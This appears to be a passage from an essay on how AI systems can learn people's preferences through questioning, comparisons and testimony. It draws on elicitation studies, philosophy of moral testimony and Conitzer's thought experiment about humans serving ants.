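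Dismissing every adapted preference would be a mistake. Someone who can no longer walk may rate her life highly because she has found other things to enjoy, and an outsider who corrected her answer would probably be wrong. Offering the resident a few months in a dry house would help to tell the cases apart, although the experience might change what she wants, as with the mink and the pool.

### Better ways of asking

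Some of these failures come from asking people too little. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions.

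Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. Questioning people led to better predictions than having them write paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference on the loaf-of-bread topic could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and the researchers saw no sign that the questions had changed people's views.

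One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". They had stated the rule with ordinary addresses in mind, and a single example that didn't fit would have shown that it was incomplete. Similarly, asking Edith about a grave that faces the hill but not the sunrise would reveal more than asking for her general views on burial.

A model has to ask good follow-up questions. *ADAPT* (2025) tested assistants that prepare food for a particular person. The ordinary models tended to ask the same three or four general questions, such as what kind of coffee she liked. A model trained to ask better questions asked for more detail, and once it had learned that she liked nuts on her cereal, it asked which kind.

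Choosing between two answers takes less effort than having a conversation. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 such choices, which a system used to tailor later answers to them. The volunteers preferred the tailored answers to GPT-4o's originals 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The system could learn quickly because it had already learned a set of features from artificial data and only had to estimate how much each one mattered to each volunteer. If none of those features had anything to do with hills, no number of comparisons would have revealed that Edith cared about a hill.

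*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts that people may form a preference while they talk about it. Its system shows a person varied examples, talks with them to help them work out what they think, and then asks about the cases where its predictions are least certain. The researchers applied it to respectful behaviour by AI agents and to moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The approach would suit Edith, who had no view about the hill and the sunrise until she saw that she had to choose.

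Klingefjord and colleagues went furthest in combining many people's testimony. They asked 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process had four steps:

1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what he or she would pay attention to in answering. If someone offered a slogan, it asked about choices that he or she had really made.
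2. The chatbot wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
3. Participants read stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one card's value to another's, and judged whether that person had become wiser.
4. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

The researchers call the result a moral graph. They ranked its values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

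Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran a rival process, in which people vote on each other's statements, and their own method scored higher on every relevant survey question. The rival process can produce vague statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", but the values in the moral graph may be vague too. Participants judged that values given in answer to other questions suited their question just as well as values given in answer to it. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new cases, but we would expect the same result if the values were broad enough to suit almost any question.

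These results can't show which method is best, because the researchers tested different things.

| Study | What people provided | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five minutes of answers | Predictions of their later judgments | Better than a written paragraph in 6 of 10 settings |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | 15 comparisons | Whether they liked tailored answers | Preferred 67% of the time |
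| Klingefjord and colleagues | An interview and votes on stories | Whether they approved of the outcome | 89.1% felt well represented |

Approval is a sensible test of a decision procedure, since people have to live with the outcome, but it is a weaker test of accuracy. People who will defend an AI answer that they rejected a minute ago might also approve of a card that a fluent chatbot wrote for them. *AI and My Values* (2026) guards against this. A model built a profile of each participant's values from casual chats, and the participant then compared pairs of unlabelled charts. One pair showed the model's profile and its opposite, and another showed the model's profile and one based on the participant's own questionnaire answers. Someone who would accept any plausible description of herself should reject the reversed profile no more often than chance.

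### Taking a judgment on someone's word

Even if Edith reports her views accurately, some philosophers doubt that anyone else should adopt them on her word. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, a meat-eater who realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing reliably and for the right reasons, so they shouldn't simply defer to others.

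Her critics think deference is often reasonable. Paulina Sliwa points out that people ask friends for moral advice all the time, for instance when they are too involved in a quarrel to judge it fairly. David Enoch argues that someone who knows another person's moral judgment is better than his own, and ignores it, takes an unnecessary risk of wronging others.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about beauty. Richard Wollheim held that a judgment of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience. Someone who has never seen a valley can say she has heard it is beautiful, but it would be odd for her to say that it is. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations. Perhaps nobody can gain knowledge of beauty from testimony, or perhaps they can, but some rule makes it improper to rely on it.

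Neither explanation causes much trouble for a planner with no sense of beauty. It only has to know that Edith finds the valley beautiful, without judging the valley itself. That is a fact about Edith, and the planner can take her word for it, much as a doctor takes a patient's word that his knee hurts. A rule against borrowing other people's taste might matter to someone who is forming her own, but the planner is designing a town for other people.

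Hills's point about understanding is more serious. Eleanor can't extend her friend's verdict from meat to leather, and a planner that has only Edith's verdict on the hill can't extend it to a drone that films a burial. A very large number of verdicts would help, but a case that looks familiar may still differ in a way that matters to people. A learner without the feeling therefore has more reason than a human newcomer to check its conclusions with the residents.

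The planner can't avoid moral judgment altogether. If residents disagree about how much the hens' interests count, their statements are good evidence of what each thinks. But if the planner simply adopted one resident's answer, it would be in Eleanor's position.

### Options that nobody can imagine

Residents can at least picture a drone, but Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers options that people couldn't conceive of at all. He assumes that an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect would have many such options. He can't give an example, because no human could have thought of it. Instead, he imagines humans who serve ants and follow the ants' own wishes, and tries out different instructions for them.

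- If the humans help only with tasks that ants recognise, they build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when one strikes, they have no idea what to do.
- If they pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters, they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies.
- If they may only give information, they can report where food is, but they can't explain infection to an ant.
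- If they may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal.
- If they may do anything except alter the anthill, they cover other planets with laboratories to protect it. The ants might have liked to settle those planets, even in slightly different hills.

In the last version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would be very different creatures. The council could give up on the question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

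This is as much a problem for inference as for testimony. The council already interprets everything the ants do and the little they can communicate, and it still can't settle the question.

Conitzer isn't convinced by the reply that the gap between people and AI may never be so wide because people can come to understand almost anything with enough time and help. He notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He accepts another reply, that most alignment researchers have less extreme systems in mind, and gives the example of an AI that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. Testimony would be most valuable to such a system, since it could supply some of what the system lacked. He also thinks people might feel safer leaving matters to a superintelligent AI if moral realism is true, meaning that there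 are facts about right and wrong for it to discover, though those facts might require something that people would hate.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which a superintelligent AI would add new values to a moral graph and people would check each step. Their participants could judge whether a change of values was an improvement even when they hadn't made that change themselves. This checking might work for many steps, as long as each was small enough to follow. But if Conitzer is right about the gap, eventually no one would understand the steps.

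His argument also seems to prove less than it first appears, because people can care about the results of an option they don't understand. No ant could grasp what an antifungal is, but if ants want anything, they presumably want their colonies to survive. Similarly, few patients understand how an anaesthetic works, but patients still have good reason to want one. De Font-Reaulx's formula handles such cases by calculating the value of an unfamiliar option from its effects on familiar outcomes. But the list of familiar outcomes may leave something out, as it did for the humans with the anteater farms. The formula also can't value an option whose appeal would lie in something entirely new, such as travel near the speed of light for an ant, because nobody can state or infer a preference about that until someone is able to have one.

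### Whether people must state human-specific values

On one view, people have to specify the values that depend on human senses and feelings, because no system could infer them. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. General principles don't imply these values.
2. Behaviour and bodily responses don't reveal them.
3. What people say reveals them directly, without inference.
4. People have these values before anybody asks.

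General principles do leave most of these values open, so the argument starts well.

The premise about behaviour and bodily responses is not true in general. The old graves show that the dead face east. Behaviour can also correct testimony. Suppose the council actually offers the family a free burial and they still refuse. If a family would refuse with probability 0.9 when the rite matters and 0.2 when it doesn't, the probability that the rite matters rises from 0.58 to about 0.86. Refusing costs the family money, so a wish to seem respectable is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

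But these sources have faults too. Gorman and Armstrong cite a study in which people clicked on more links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted, so a system that treated clicks as preferences would have made the service worse. A racing pulse at a graveside might come from grief, anger or the climb. No record of the old town can show how residents would choose between the hill and the sunrise, but a resident who has thought about it can answer in a sentence. People can also describe imaginary cases and rule out explanations, as the family did when they said they would refuse a free burial.

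Interpreting testimony still requires inference. The planner's conclusion about the family ranged from 0.58 to 0.875, depending on the assumptions made about why they spoke. Even an honest answer may reflect how the question was asked, or a long habit of expecting little.

People also don't always have a value before someone asks about it. If Edith began to prefer the hill on her walk round the site, the planner couldn't have inferred that preference the week before, and Edith couldn't have stated it, because she hadn't yet had the chance to form it.

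Testimony is often the easiest evidence of a human-specific value to get, and sometimes the only practical evidence. But a system that learns from testimony is still inferring a preference from data, so the argument fails as a claim about evidence.

A better argument for asking people is that they have the authority to decide, so the planner should ask Edith about the grave even if it is sure what she will say. But this argument doesn't apply only to human-specific values, or to all of them. A patient's consent to an operation matters even if all he wants is relief from pain, which many animals also want. A dislike of the smell of a slaughterhouse depends on human noses, but the planner can put the slaughterhouse downwind of the houses without asking anyone.
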